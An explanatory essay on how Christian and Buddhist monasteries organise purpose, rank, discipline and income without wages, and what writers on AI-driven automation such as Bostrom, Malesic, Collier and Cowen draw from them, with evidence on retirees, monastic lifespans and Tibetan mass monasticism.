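# Monasteries as a model of purposeful life without paid work after AI

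## How monasteries organise life without wages

In a post-work society, most people no longer need, or can no longer find, paid work. If AI takes over most paid work, people will need another source of income, and many will also need another source of purpose. Some writers on automation look to monasteries for an answer, because Christian and Buddhist monastics (monks and nuns, who live under a religious rule, usually in a community) have had purpose, daily discipline and social standing without wages for more than fifteen centuries.

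The concern about purpose owes much to research on unemployment. In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda helped study Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982) she distinguished a job's income from its five latent benefits: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and regular activity. A government could replace the income with a cash payment and still leave people without these benefits.

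Monastics receive no wages, but most of them work. *Thomas Aquinas and the Qualification of Monastic Labor* (2024) describes the first monasteries in Egypt as large, coordinated communities of labour. An early account of a house of 300 monks at Panopolis lists fifteen tailors, seven smiths, four carpenters, twelve camel-drivers and fifteen fullers, who cleaned and finished cloth. Their surplus went to women's convents and to prisons. In the thirteenth century the theologian Thomas Aquinas gave four purposes for manual work: to obtain food, to prevent idleness, to curb bodily desire, and to have something to give to the poor. A wage could serve the first and last of these purposes, but only doing the work serves the other two.

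### The Benedictine arrangement

Benedictine monasteries follow the Rule of Benedict, which governs prayer, work, property and rank. Benedict of Nursia, an Italian abbot, wrote it around 530, according to the introduction to *The Rule of Benedict* (Benedict of Nursia, Stasiak and Hagan). It was one of about 25 monastic rules from the period, and a synod at Aachen made it the standard in 816–819.

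Benedict sets out the working day in chapter 48 of his Rule, titled *The Daily Manual Labor* in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's translation. It opens with "Idleness is the enemy of the soul", so the day has fixed times for manual work and for *lectio divina*, the slow reading of scripture. The hours are Roman, each a twelfth of the daylight, so they are longer in summer. From Easter to October the monks work from the first hour to about the fourth, read until the midday service, eat and rest, then work again from early afternoon until evening prayer. In winter they read through the second hour and work until the ninth. In Lent, the period of fasting before Easter, they read until the end of the third hour and work until the end of the tenth.

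Benedict did not trust monks to keep to this unsupervised. His Rule has one or two senior monks go round the monastery during reading time, looking for anyone who is bored, idle or chatting. Monks who cannot or will not read are given other work, and the sick get light work or a craft. He adds that if poverty forces the monks to bring in the harvest themselves, they should not be sad, because those who live by the work of their hands are truly monks. The remark suggests that other people often did the heaviest farm work. In the early 1100s the Cistercians, reformers who wanted to follow the Rule more literally, made such a division formal by creating a second group of monks, the lay brothers, who handled practical matters while the choir monks concentrated on prayer.

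Monastic days still follow this pattern. *The Monastic Day*, by the Monastery of Christ in the Desert, describes a weekday at a Benedictine abbey in New Mexico:

| Time | What the monks do |
|---|---|
| 3:40 a.m. | Wake to the bell |
| 4:00 | Vigils, about an hour of psalms and readings, then private prayer, reading or breakfast |
| 5:45 | Lauds, the dawn service, followed by Mass and about an hour for breakfast, reading or rest |
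| 8:30 | A meeting to settle the day's jobs, such as cooking, laundry, gardening, bookkeeping and computer work |
| 8:45 | Terce, a short service, then work until about 12:40 p.m. (the newest members have classes until 10:00) |
| 1:00 p.m. | Sext, another short service, then the main meal, in silence while someone reads aloud, then dishes and rest |
| 3:30 | None, the third short service, then coffee or tea and an hour of *lectio divina* |
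| 5:15 | Half an hour of silent prayer together |
| 5:50 | Vespers, the evening service, then an optional supper |
| 7:10 | A reading from the Rule, with the abbot's commentary |
| 7:30 | Compline, the last service, then silence until after Mass the next day |

Monks in vows there work a little under four hours a day. Monks elsewhere work longer. Mepkin Abbey's *Our Daily Life* lists two work periods totalling four hours and forty minutes, and Conception Abbey's *Daily Monastic Schedule* lists two totalling five hours and forty-five minutes. George Mason University's *The Daily Life of the Monk* reconstructs a sixth-century summer day with more than eight hours of work and an eleventh-century day with little more than two, when extra services took up much of the time. That page gives no sources for its clock times, so they are only a rough guide.

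The timetable provides discipline as well as structure. Benedictines in Chicago write in *Benedictine Life* that getting out of bed can be hard even after many years, but they go to the services however they feel. Benedict punishes lateness with embarrassment. A monk who comes late to a service loses his usual place and stands last or apart, where everyone can see him, and a monk who keeps coming late to meals has to eat alone.

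Monks earn nothing for their work. In chapter 33 of his Rule, Benedict forbids them to own anything, including a book, a writing tablet or a pen. The abbot inspects their beds for hidden possessions. He gives each monk what he needs, regardless of how much the monk produces, so some may receive more than others. Benedict writes that a monk who needs less should be thankful and one who needs more should be humble about it.

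Under chapter 35 of the Rule of St Benedict, all the monks take weekly turns in the kitchen, except the sick and those with some crucial duty. At the end of the week the outgoing cook washes the towels, returns the utensils clean and intact, and joins the incoming cook in washing everyone's feet. On Sunday both kneel in church and ask the others for their prayers.

Benedict is warier of skilled work. In chapter 57, *The Craftsmen of the Monastery* in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's translation, craftsmen may practise their craft if the abbot agrees. A craftsman who becomes proud of his skill and starts to think he is doing the monastery a favour must stop until he humbles himself and the abbot tells him to resume. When the monastery sells what craftsmen make, it should charge a little less than outside sellers do. *The Artisans of the Monastery* (2025), a commentary by the Erie Benedictines, a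 community of sisters in Pennsylvania, draws the lesson that nobody should practise an art for money. The chapter also goes against status, one of Jahoda's latent benefits, because Benedict deliberately separates it from skill, while people outside the monastery often gain status by being good at their jobs.

Benedict's Rule sets weekly turns in the main kitchen and year-long terms in the guests' kitchen, and it lets a craftsman keep his craft if he stays humble. Some modern accounts exaggerate how much rotation Benedict required. In 2026 The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical publisher, ran an article on work and AI in which a monk might cook one year, garden the next and copy manuscripts the year after. The Rule does not require monks to change jobs every year.

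Chapter 58 of the Rule sets out the stages by which a newcomer joins. He first has to keep knocking at the door for four or five days and put up with a poor reception. After a few days in the guest quarters, he moves to the novitiate, a trial of monastic life before taking vows. A senior monk watches over him and tells him about all the hardships ahead. The monks read him the whole Rule after two months, again after six more, and again after another four. He is free to leave until he takes his vows of obedience, stability (staying in that monastery) and *conversatio*, the monastic way of life. He gives his property to the poor or to the monastery, and the monks store his old clothes in case he ever leaves. Many monasteries now add three years of temporary commitment between the novitiate and the final vows.

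A monk's date of entry also determines his rank. Under chapter 63 of the Rule of Saint Benedict, *Seniority in the Community* in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's translation, a man who arrived at the second hour of the day is junior to one who arrived at the first, whatever their ages or positions in the outside world. Monks receive Communion and stand in choir in this order, and a junior gets up to offer his seat when a senior passes. The abbot can promote or demote a monk, and the community can elect its lowest-ranked member as abbot if he is the wisest candidate. Most monks, however, gain standing by staying, and others can't overtake them by working faster or better.

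In a monastery, purpose comes from the religious aim of the whole life. The senior monk must find out above all whether a newcomer "truly seeks God". Benedict calls the community's prayer the Work of God and puts it ahead of every other task. Manual work has a humbler purpose, which *The Daily Manual Labor* (Erie Benedictines, 2026) describes as taking responsibility for building up the community.

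### The Buddhist arrangement

Buddhist monks and nuns live under the Vinaya, a body of rules that tradition traces to the Buddha. *Theravāda Collection on Monastic Law* (Brahmali, 2021) translates the version used in Theravada, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka, Thailand and Myanmar. The core of this version is a code of 227 rules for monks. According to Ṭhānissaro's *Bhikkhu Pāṭimokkha*, the Buddha made these rules one at a time in response to particular incidents, partly to protect the faith of the laypeople on whom the monks depend.

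Buddhist rules on money are much stricter than Benedict's, which let a monastery sell goods as long as no monk kept the proceeds. According to Brahm's *Vinaya Monks and Money*, Buddhist monks and nuns may not accept money for themselves, have a layperson keep it for them (in a personal bank account, for example), or use it to buy or sell things for themselves. Brahm rejects the argument that these rules cover only gold and silver. A donor may still leave funds with a lay steward, who manages them on the monk's behalf to pay for what the monk needs. Vinaya Class' *Money* says the purpose is to spare monks the complications of buying and selling.

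Other rules stop monks from growing their own food. In *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka*, people complain that monks at Āḷavī are harming living things by digging the ground, and having others dig it, for building work. The Buddha then forbids monks to dig or to have anyone dig for them. The translation in dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka* gives public confidence as the reason, because people regarded the earth as conscious. A separate rule against damaging plants is broad enough to cover pruning, according to *The Living Plant Chapter*, a guide to that group of rules.

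A monk who keeps all these rules cannot earn, buy or farm his food, so he collects it. On the morning alms round, monks carry their bowls through a village or town, and lay donors (believers outside the monastery who support it) put food in the bowls. Monks eat the food before noon and may not store it for the next day. Donors believe that giving brings them merit, the spiritual benefit of a good act. The round also trains monks in conduct, and the 75 rules of etiquette in the *Sekhiya* include how to receive and eat almsfood. Monks follow the rules differently from one tradition to another, according to Access to Insight's *The Bhikkhus' Rules*.

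Theravada monks have chores as well. *Protocols* describes fourteen sets of duties, including what a monk does on arriving at a monastery and how the resident monks receive him. Monks also sweep, clean their lodgings and look after their teachers. But their main occupation is training the mind through meditation and study, with the aim of becoming free from suffering. This aim gives their life its purpose, and ordinary labour plays a smaller part in it than in Benedictine life.

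A Buddhist monk's status depends on how many years ago he was ordained. Monks count these years in rainy seasons, because they stay in one place for three months of each one, a custom that *Rains-residence* traces to Indian wanderers before the Buddha's time. In the Sacred Texts translation, the Buddha tells monks to follow seniority in greetings and in sharing out the best seat, water and food. Seniority was at first mainly a matter of honour, but it came to bring material advantages too. *Chapter Eighteen* of a modern handbook on the Vinaya points out that the early texts recommend distributing the community's robe cloth by lot, while a later commentary gives the best cloth and lodgings to the most senior monks.

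Discipline works through the same ranking. The worst offences lead to expulsion for life. For the next most serious, Ṭhānissaro explains, a monk spends six days on probation. He loses his seniority, cannot go anywhere without four other monks, and has to confess every day to each monk in the monastery. Only a meeting of twenty monks can restore him. The Buddha saw no use for physical force because he thought a monk who had to be forced would not benefit from the training. The penalties depend on a monk caring what the others think of him, and Ṭhānissaro admits that they may not trouble a hardened offender.

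### Communal labour in Chan and Zen

Chinese monks inherited the Vinaya's restrictions on farming, but the Chan school, better known by its Japanese name, Zen, came to treat manual work as part of a monk's training. Chan Buddhists traditionally credit this change to Baizhang Huaihai (749–814), a Tang dynasty abbot. According to the story, Baizhang worked alongside the other monks into old age. When they felt sorry for him and hid his tools, he refused to eat, explaining that "a day without work is a day without food."

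The Chinese term for this shared work is *puqing*, roughly "general invitation", because the call to work goes to senior and junior monks alike. A collection of Baizhang's sayings shows how he dealt with the ban on digging. When someone asks whether a person who cuts grass, fells trees and turns over soil will suffer for it in a future life, he answers that it depends on the person, particularly on whether they work out of greed and attachment.

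Historians treat Baizhang's role with caution. No monastic code from his lifetime survives, and the oldest surviving full Chan code dates from 1103. By then, large Chan monasteries also drew income from estates that tenants farmed, so the monks' own labour probably supplied only part of their food.

In a Zen monastery work counts as religious practice, so sweeping a path has the same purpose as sitting in meditation. Monks move between the two at the sound of bells and wooden boards. Seniority matters here too, as do the posts monks hold. In 1237 the Japanese Zen master Dōgen wrote a manual for the monastery's head cook that treats the post as an honour for experienced and committed monks, whereas Benedict had monks take turns in the kitchen so that everyone would serve. Baizhang's saying makes food depend on work, which is closer to the logic of a wage than anything in the Vinaya, although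 in the story he applies it only to himself.

### Where the money comes from

A monastery needs an income even if its members have none, and the usual sources are alms, endowed land and trade. Theravada monasteries rely mainly on gifts, including food and buildings. In the *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka*, the Buddha thanks a merchant of Rājagaha for an early gift of dwellings. The Franciscan and Dominican friars of medieval Europe also lived on alms. Older European monasteries and the large Chan houses drew much of their income from land given by benefactors. Many Christian monasteries now sell what they make. The Trappist monks of the Abbey of Gethsemani in Kentucky, who follow the Rule of Benedict, write in *A balanced, hidden life* that they earn their living from fruitcake and bourbon fudge.

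## What writers on automation take from the monastery

### Purpose without wages

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI development went well and superintelligent machines made human labour obsolete. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom divides the resulting loss of purpose into two problems. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of jobs. "Deep redundancy" extends to the things people now do for themselves, which machines would also do better. Exercise would lose its point if tiny robots could train a person's muscles overnight, and so would study if AI could write new knowledge straight into the brain. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem and gives most of the book to deep redundancy.

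Bostrom proposes a "leisure culture" for shallow redundancy, the condition of a society that has lost only its jobs. This culture would teach people to live well without employment by encouraging hobbies, spirituality, the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation. Higher incomes would not be enough to create it. He told The Independent that people have used most of their gains in productivity to buy more things rather than work less. He wants a culture that "emphasises enjoyment and appreciation rather than usefulness and efficiency".

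He argues that people already live this way in some places and at some ages. Hammerton praises the book's case studies of historical precedents for a leisure culture. Another review, Bayesian Investor's *deep utopia* (2024), gives two modern examples, retirement and the end of child labour. Retired people and children have no jobs, yet they are not generally seen as failures. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from how other people regard it, which could change.

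*If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, an Economist article about Bostrom's book, lists monastics among five groups whose lives hint at how people might spend their time in future. The others are aristocrats, bohemians, athletes and the retired. The magazine does not credit the list to Bostrom.

Among groups that live without paid work, monastics are arguably the best evidence that such a life can go well. Aristocrats had fortunes, and most retired people have a pension and a career behind them. Monks own nothing, yet their communities have lasted in very different societies. Their example counters the suspicion that people can live well without a wage only if they are rich or have already proved themselves at work.

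Monasteries are weaker evidence for a life without work. Benedictines and Zen monks spend much of the day working together, although The Economist writes that monastics "live within themselves". Their life is also very different from Bostrom's leisure culture, where people would choose their own pastimes. Monks follow a fixed timetable and limit several of the pleasures he recommends, including food and conversation.

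Another part of *Deep Utopia* comes closer to the monastic ideal. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which people could no longer do if machines did everything better. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good that already exists. A monk who spends hours in prayer with no visible result already lives somewhat like this. Hammerton complains that Bostrom does not defend his theory against its rivals or explain how much a lack of meaning should count against a life full of pleasure. Bostrom is wary of people who rank their own way of life highest. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he finds it a little funny that philosophers who ask what the best human life is decide it is the philosopher's, though he adds that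 they may be right.

### Ritual when machines can do everything

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander draws on Bostrom's book for a defence of religious ritual that still applies when machines outperform people at every task. He arranges Bostrom's proposals by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. With advanced enough technology, people could have their brains stimulated to feel bliss or a sense that life is meaningful. Someone who thinks that is cheating could spend a lifetime appreciating art. Someone who also wants a chance of failure could climb Everest without help. Someone who wants to make a difference to others could climb it for the sake of a person who has pledged to be sad unless the climb succeeds. Alexander finds this last idea gimmicky, because the second person has created a need just to give the climber a purpose.

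Ritual does better by this standard. A robot can't go to church for someone at Easter or fast for them on Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of atonement. Alexander suggests that atheists might get a similar effect by honouring their ancestors. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfil that wish.

The argument works because a fast has no product apart from the person's own fasting. A machine that bakes better bread makes the baker's effort unnecessary, but a machine cannot fast for someone. Benedictines already treat prayer and labour differently. Jonathan Malesic, a writer who stayed at the Monastery of Christ in the Desert in 2017 and described it in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, notes that medieval monks were early adopters of water mills. Yet Benedictines have made no effort in fifteen centuries to speed up their prayers. Vespers at Christ in the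 Desert takes half an hour, about twice as long as in the religious communities Malesic had visited at Catholic universities. The text is the same, but the monks in the desert sing it and draw out every syllable.

Ritual may even gain from automation. *After Automation, Meaning Shines Brighter* (Levenstrong, 2026) gives the example of the Camino de Santiago, the old pilgrimage route across northern Spain. Fewer than a thousand people finished it in 1985, long after cars and trains had removed any need to walk. In 2025 several hundred thousand people walked it, and most of them flew to the start. Levenstrong argues that people have to be able to decline a practice before they can choose it, and that choosing it gives it meaning. He admits that some practices die when nobody needs them, so the Camino shows only that a revival is possible. Walking it is also a much smaller commitment than joining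 a monastery, since a pilgrim goes home after a few weeks.

Monks pray on behalf of other people, which does not quite fit the claim that nobody can pray by proxy. Father Simeon, who trains the novices at Christ in the Desert, told Malesic that young monks have to learn to live "a life of prayer for the world". The argument therefore depends on the people they pray for caring that a human being is praying. Bostrom thinks they might. In the interview with Bi, he names priests among the workers people may want to be human even if a machine could do everything they do.

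Alexander has his own doubts about ritual. He imagines people so intelligent that they could work out which religion, if any, is true. If none were, religious ritual would lose its basis. If one were, people would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church would become like paying taxes. He also asks how people with no unmet needs could pray to God, or how they could confess and atone if technology could remove the wish to sin.

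These objections apply mainly to deep redundancy. People who had lost only their jobs to AI would still fall ill, grieve and die, and would still disagree about God. Even in a richer world, need is only one reason to pray. Many of the 150 psalms that the monks at Christ in the Desert sing every week are songs of praise or thanks. The objection may be more serious for Buddhist monks, whose training aims at freedom from suffering. If a machine could give people that freedom directly, much of the training would lose its purpose, unless the insight gained through training also matters.

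Bostrom briefly suggests setting aside zones where the technology does not work, for people such as climbers who want the danger on Everest to be real. Alexander wonders whether people could also enter such a zone to forget the answer about God and recover their faith, or to farm knowing that they will go hungry if the corn fails. A monastery is a mild version of such a zone, because its members agree to live without things that are freely available outside.

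### Limiting work

Malesic, who had left an academic career exhausted, wanted to know how a community could work only a few hours a day and give up a business that was doing well. He does not think the lesson of the monastery is about living without work.

In the mid-1990s the monks of Christ in the Desert ran a web-design business. They spent their mornings at a dozen computers in a room with a dirt floor, making web pages that looked like medieval manuscripts. They connected to the internet through a single mobile phone, which cost more than a thousand dollars a month. They sold mainly to Catholic parishes and dioceses, and the Vatican also placed an order. Brother Mary-Aquinas Woodworth, a former systems analyst who had started the business, predicted in 1996 that it would quadruple the monastery's revenue. He planned an office in Santa Fe or a larger city and hoped to hire as many as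 200 people.

The monks closed the service in 1998. They could not work eighteen-hour shifts to fill orders, or answer clients while they were praying, studying or eating. Brother Mary-Aquinas said he often needed eight to ten hours to understand a problem, but the monks' working day was about half that long. Abbot Philip Lawrence told Malesic that he could not justify the labour, because monks took a long time to learn the work and soon afterwards he had to send them away to study theology. Mari Graña, who wrote a history of the monastery, found that filling orders had begun to take over the contemplative life it was supposed to support.

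An ordinary company with so many orders would have hired more staff or asked for overtime. The abbot could refuse both because he had a purpose to judge the business against. The monks apply the same rule to each working day. Malesic asked Father Simeon, a former defence attorney, what a monk does when the bell rings at 12:40 and he has not finished his work. "You get over it," he replied. One elderly monk had been cataloguing the library since 2003 and was still far from finished when Malesic met him fourteen years later.

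The guests found this harder. When the monks had no work for them one morning, they looked for windows to clean and weeds to pull. The next day Father Simeon gave them newsletters to put in envelopes and told them to take their time, drink coffee and talk. They stuffed 11,000 envelopes in under two hours, although nobody gained anything from their speed, and Malesic was left wondering what to do next.

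Malesic adds a Catholic argument about why people work. In the 1981 encyclical *Laborem exercens*, Pope John Paul II wrote that work has ethical value because the one who does it is a person, so work takes its dignity from the worker. Berkeley Merchant, who runs a brewery in which the monastery has a financial interest, sees the same belief in how the monks leave the chapel. At the end of each service, every monk bows to the altar and then to the brother opposite him, regardless of how much either has produced. On this view, monks do not work to justify their existence, and people who lose their jobs to machines are worth no less than before.

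The monks do not find this easy to believe. Father Simeon says young brothers are often anxious about their work and want to prove themselves, because they are giving their lives away without seeing any results. On Monday mornings the monks also hear a reading from Saint Paul, who wrote that anyone unwilling to work should not eat. His rule is about willingness, so it does not condemn people who cannot find work. But it means that monks see labour as something they owe one another, which is hard to carry over to a society that does not need people's labour.

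Malesic's case is more useful to people who work too much than to people who have no work. He doesn't think everyone should join a monastery, but recommends limiting work and putting moral and spiritual well-being above it. People without jobs have no work to limit. They need the other part of the monastic day, for which the monks stop work at 12:40. The closure of the web business shows that the community valued this part of the day more than success, though perhaps not every member did. Brother Mary-Aquinas left the same year, and a talented weaver and a furniture maker also left to pursue their crafts.

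### Whether rank by seniority prevents rivalry

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier accepts the common prediction that relationships will be what remains once machines do everything else, but doubts that people would treat one another well without work as a source of respect. Collier looks at groups that already lived mainly through their relationships.

The first is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. The duke of Saint-Simon, who wrote famous memoirs of it, spent much of his life in disputes over rank, including one over whether certain magistrates could wear their ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. Catherine the Great described similar gossip and manoeuvring at the Russian court.

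Collier's second, milder example is a group of upper-class women in a Midwestern American city, whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied in the 1980s. Nearly all of them had never needed a job. They sat on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities and raised money from other rich people. Several admitted they might not be achieving much, and one spoke of an "illusion of being useful". Their volunteering helped maintain their social circle. A woman from an equally grand family elsewhere still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into the city.

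The third group is the Italian Americans of Boston's West End, where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958. Most of the men had jobs, but they took little pride in them and spent their free time with relatives and childhood friends. The residents had a warm social life but punished anyone who departed from its norms. For example, other children might bully a boy for doing too well at school. They also distrusted anyone who tried to lead them, so they failed to organise when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood.

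Collier concludes from these cases that people whose dignity depends on belonging to a group start to police who belongs and how members behave. A job offers another way to earn respect, through skill and contribution. Collier cites interviews with workers who were relieved to return after the COVID-19 lockdowns and who liked feeling competent and respected. Some wider evidence supports this view. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) concludes that unemployed people see less of others mainly because they have lost money and social standing, and that losing the workplace as a meeting place matters much less.

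None of Collier's cases is a monastery or a society without work. The society women lived on family money and their husbands' earnings, and the West Enders had jobs. Collier also acknowledges that the Boston case has a selection effect, because people who wanted a white-collar career had already moved out.

Rank by seniority helps protect monasteries from the rivalry seen at Versailles, because nobody can change their date of entry by flattery or gossip. But hereditary rank was also supposed to be fixed, and the courtiers still fought. Saint-Simon hated the king partly for raising his illegitimate children above their proper place. A Benedictine abbot can also move monks up or down, so seniority prevents rivalry only if he rarely uses that power and the other monks trust him when he does.

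Seniority does not address Collier's other worry, the policing of members. Monasteries police their members openly, as Benedict's patrols for idlers and the Buddhist system of probation show. But monasteries have two advantages over the West End. They write down their rules, so members know what they can be punished for, and they take in strangers. Christ in the Desert has so many brothers from abroad that some monks spend work periods on immigration paperwork, whereas West Enders were suspicious even of lifelong neighbours from other ethnic groups.

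A monastery still cannot offer the kind of respect Collier most wants to keep. Benedict takes a craftsman off his work if he grows proud of his skill, and people who want recognition for what they do may find that unbearable. They could leave a monastery more easily than a whole society run on the same principle.

### Whether meaning will be scarce

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicted "a surfeit of meaning" for quite a long time, rather than a shortage. He argued that strong AI will force people to rebuild almost every institution, including companies, universities and governments, and that the stakes will be so high that people will find it exhausting. He does not expect mass unemployment, because there will be new jobs, including gathering data for AI and taking part in experiments. He expects ambitious people to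 work harder for now, since those who learn to use AI early will have a large advantage.

Cowen expects more leisure, much of it late in life. People already work hard for decades and then have a long retirement, and he thinks AI will exaggerate this pattern. If he is right, few people will soon need the kind of purpose a monastery offers, and many of those who do will be old. The objection that a contemplative life needs early training may then apply to them.

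Cowen largely uses "meaning" to refer to drama and high stakes. The latent benefits of work that Jahoda describes, such as status and a structure for the day, are more ordinary, and a person can lack them in dramatic times, as the unemployed villagers of Marienthal did during one of the most turbulent decades in Austrian history. Cowen expects many successful professionals in London to lose their position to people who are obsessed with AI, although he thinks the professionals will find other, less prestigious jobs.

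Chapman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*. He argues that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many others enjoy the company more than the tasks. He thinks a greatly improved version of village life could give them that company without the tedium. *What is Work For?* (2026) partly supports his first point, since only one-third of the workers in its survey reported getting a sense of purpose, learning or contribution to society from their jobs. That is still a large number of people, and others may depend on work for status or routine without finding it meaningful. Chapman acknowledges that village life can seem constricted and repetitive, and his version would also have to avoid the problems of the West End, which Gans called an urban village.

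### Selection, faith and funding

The comparison with monasteries depends partly on who joins them. Bostrom wants a leisure culture for everyone, while monasteries admit people who ask to enter, and some who would rather do something else leave, as Brother Mary-Aquinas did. The contentment of the monks who remain may therefore be a selection effect.

The writers also differ on the role of faith. Bostrom treats spirituality as one rewarding interest among many. Most of Alexander's examples of ritual require belief, and his secular substitute is honouring one's ancestors. Malesic thinks people outside the monastery can adopt its limits on work, but the monks he met accept those limits because they believe prayer matters more than work.

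Bostrom assumes that machines will produce enough for everyone, so his leisure culture needs no donors, though someone would still have to share out what the machines make. The monastery of Christ in the Desert, by contrast, still had to support itself when it gave up its most promising business, and it now relies heavily on paying guests and donations. Its monks do only a little of the brewing of their beer, because the company that makes it could not run on monastic labour alone.

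## Whether monastic life suits more than a self-selected few

Monks and nuns choose their way of life, and their communities decide whom to admit. A Benedictine newcomer has to ask repeatedly before the monks let him in, and he can leave at any time before his vows. A worker who loses a job to an AI system has made no such choice. The success of monasteries may therefore show only that an unusual minority can live well without wages.

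A simple example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people in a town lose their jobs, and only 50 are temperamentally suited to monastic life. In a monastery, 90% of the suited people would be content, compared with 20% of the rest. Sixty people apply, of whom 40 are suited and 20 are not. On average, 36 of the suited applicants and 4 of the others would be content. If the remaining 20 leave during the novitiate, a visitor will find 40 monks, all content. But if all 1,000 people had entered, only 235 would have been content. More hopefully, those 235 include 195 people who never applied.

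### Leaving work by choice

Research on people outside monasteries suggests that choice matters a great deal. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Stephanie Chan, Adam Bales, Katherine Hermann and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind review studies of five populations: unemployed people, lottery winners, retirees, financially dependent spouses, and citizens of the Gulf states, where governments have long provided well-paid jobs.

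Unemployed people and retirees both live without a job, but retirees generally fare much better. Even in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a 79% higher death rate in the year they lost them, and it was still 11% higher twenty years later. In large American surveys, over 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. However, wellbeing declines among the 20–30% of retirees who feel they were forced to stop working, much as it does among the unemployed. Mothers at home show a similar pattern. In one study, those who wanted a job were worse adjusted than mothers who worked mainly for the money and would have preferred to stay at home.

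A monk has more in common with a willing retiree than with someone who has been laid off, so these findings support the objection. But they may overstate the effect of choice, because people who expect to enjoy retirement are more likely to choose it. Social expectations matter too. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Retirement gave them an accepted reason for not having a job, even though they had not chosen to lose theirs. A monastery also gives its members such a reason, and other institutions might do the same for people displaced by AI.

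Chan and colleagues also find that other activities can replace some of what a job provides. Older adults benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week, especially if they feel appreciated, and gain little more beyond two hours. Hobbies also help. Looking after grandchildren occasionally is good for mental health, but being their main carer can be a strain. Most of this evidence comes from people who have already had a career, but it suggests that many people could manage with much less structure than a monastery imposes.

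Few people seem to want to give up work altogether. In American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working, although many used the money to work less or take longer breaks.

Chan and colleagues also warn about dependence, which can make a bad arrangement hard to leave. Women who divorce after the age of 50 see their standard of living fall by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, partly because many gave up paid work to raise children. Gulf governments cut subsidies after oil prices crashed in the 2010s and often responded to protests with repression. Monks are dependent too. A Benedictine who has given away his property can leave after his vows, but he has little to live on.

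### Lifespans in German cloisters

The best long-term data on monastics concern how long they live. In 1997 the demographer Marc Luy began studying religious communities to find out why women outlive men. Nuns and monks live in very similar conditions, so biology should account for more of any difference in their lifespans. He used the communities' registers, which record when each member was born, entered, and died or left. In *Causes of Male Excess Mortality* (2003), he compared more than 11,000 Bavarian nuns and monks with the general German population between 1890 and 1995. His *Sex differences in health and mortality* (2011) describes a dataset of 11,980 people from eleven German cloisters.

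The gap in life expectancy between women and men grew considerably in the general population after the Second World War, but nuns outlived monks by a year at most. The gap was smaller in the cloisters mainly because monks lived longer than other men. Luy told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that monks' advantage over ordinary men is four to five years, while nuns have a much smaller advantage over ordinary women.

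Selection could explain part of this. Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024), in *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, note that monasteries check applicants' health and turn away people with serious illnesses, and in some periods even mild ones. People who enter may also have more willpower and look after themselves better. Monks who leave also drop out of the calculation from that date, so if unhappy or unhealthy monks leave more often, those who remain will look better than the group that entered.

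But selection probably does not explain all of the monks' longer lives. Nuns also volunteered and passed through admission, yet they gained few extra years, though this may be partly because many in earlier periods worked as hospital nurses and caught tuberculosis. Among monks, the less educated gained most. Schmitz and colleagues studied 2,421 monks born between 1840 and 1959. They compared "padres", who had university degrees and often led the monastery, with "brothers", who worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers, and found no statistically significant difference in survival in any generation. In the general population of Austria, men with a degree live about seven years longer than men with only compulsory schooling, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Less educated monks do not die earlier* (2025). Earlier research had found that highly educated monks live about as long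 as highly educated men outside. Selection could explain this pattern only if it favoured healthy brothers much more strongly than healthy padres, and Schmitz and colleagues see no good reason to think it did.

The monks' longevity is encouraging, but it does not show that they find their lives meaningful. They may live longer because of secure housing, safe work, medical care and company, which a society could provide without requiring vows.

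The registers also give a rough idea of how many monks leave. Schmitz and colleagues excluded 405 of 2,857 monks because they had died or left before the age of 30, so at most 14% of the recorded monks had left by that age. The rate among all newcomers is probably higher, because the registers record the taking of vows and may omit novices who gave up before that point. The 14% also excludes anyone who left later in life.

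### Mass monasticism in Tibet

Tibet before 1959 is the best test of what happens when monasteries do not select for a calling. The anthropologist Melvyn Goldstein calls its system mass monasticism, because it recruited a large share of the male population for life. In *Tibetan Buddhism and Mass Monasticism* (2010), he cites estimates of 115,000 to 120,000 monks in the 1950s, or 20% to 30% of all males, though he considers these figures crude. *Comparing Historical Tibetan Population Estimates with the Monks and Nuns* (Ryavec and Bowman, 2021) estimates that about 18% of males in Central Tibet were monks and about 6% of females were nuns. The monk figure uses a list of 81,998 monks and a total population estimated from farmland and grain yields, since no adequate census exists. In medieval Europe, no more than 3% of males had religious occupations.

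Tibetan monasteries reached this scale by taking children. Parents usually handed over a son between the ages of 6 and 12. Some wanted religious merit, some could not feed another child, and others wanted to avoid dividing the family's land. Monasteries formally asked each boy whether he wanted to join, but his answer made little difference. If he ran away, older monks brought him back by force, and if he reached home, his parents sent him back. Some monasteries could even conscript boys as a tax.

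Monks who told Goldstein about running away as children laughed at how foolish they had been. Their testimony also has a selection effect, since men who had stayed were the most likely to think running away had been foolish.

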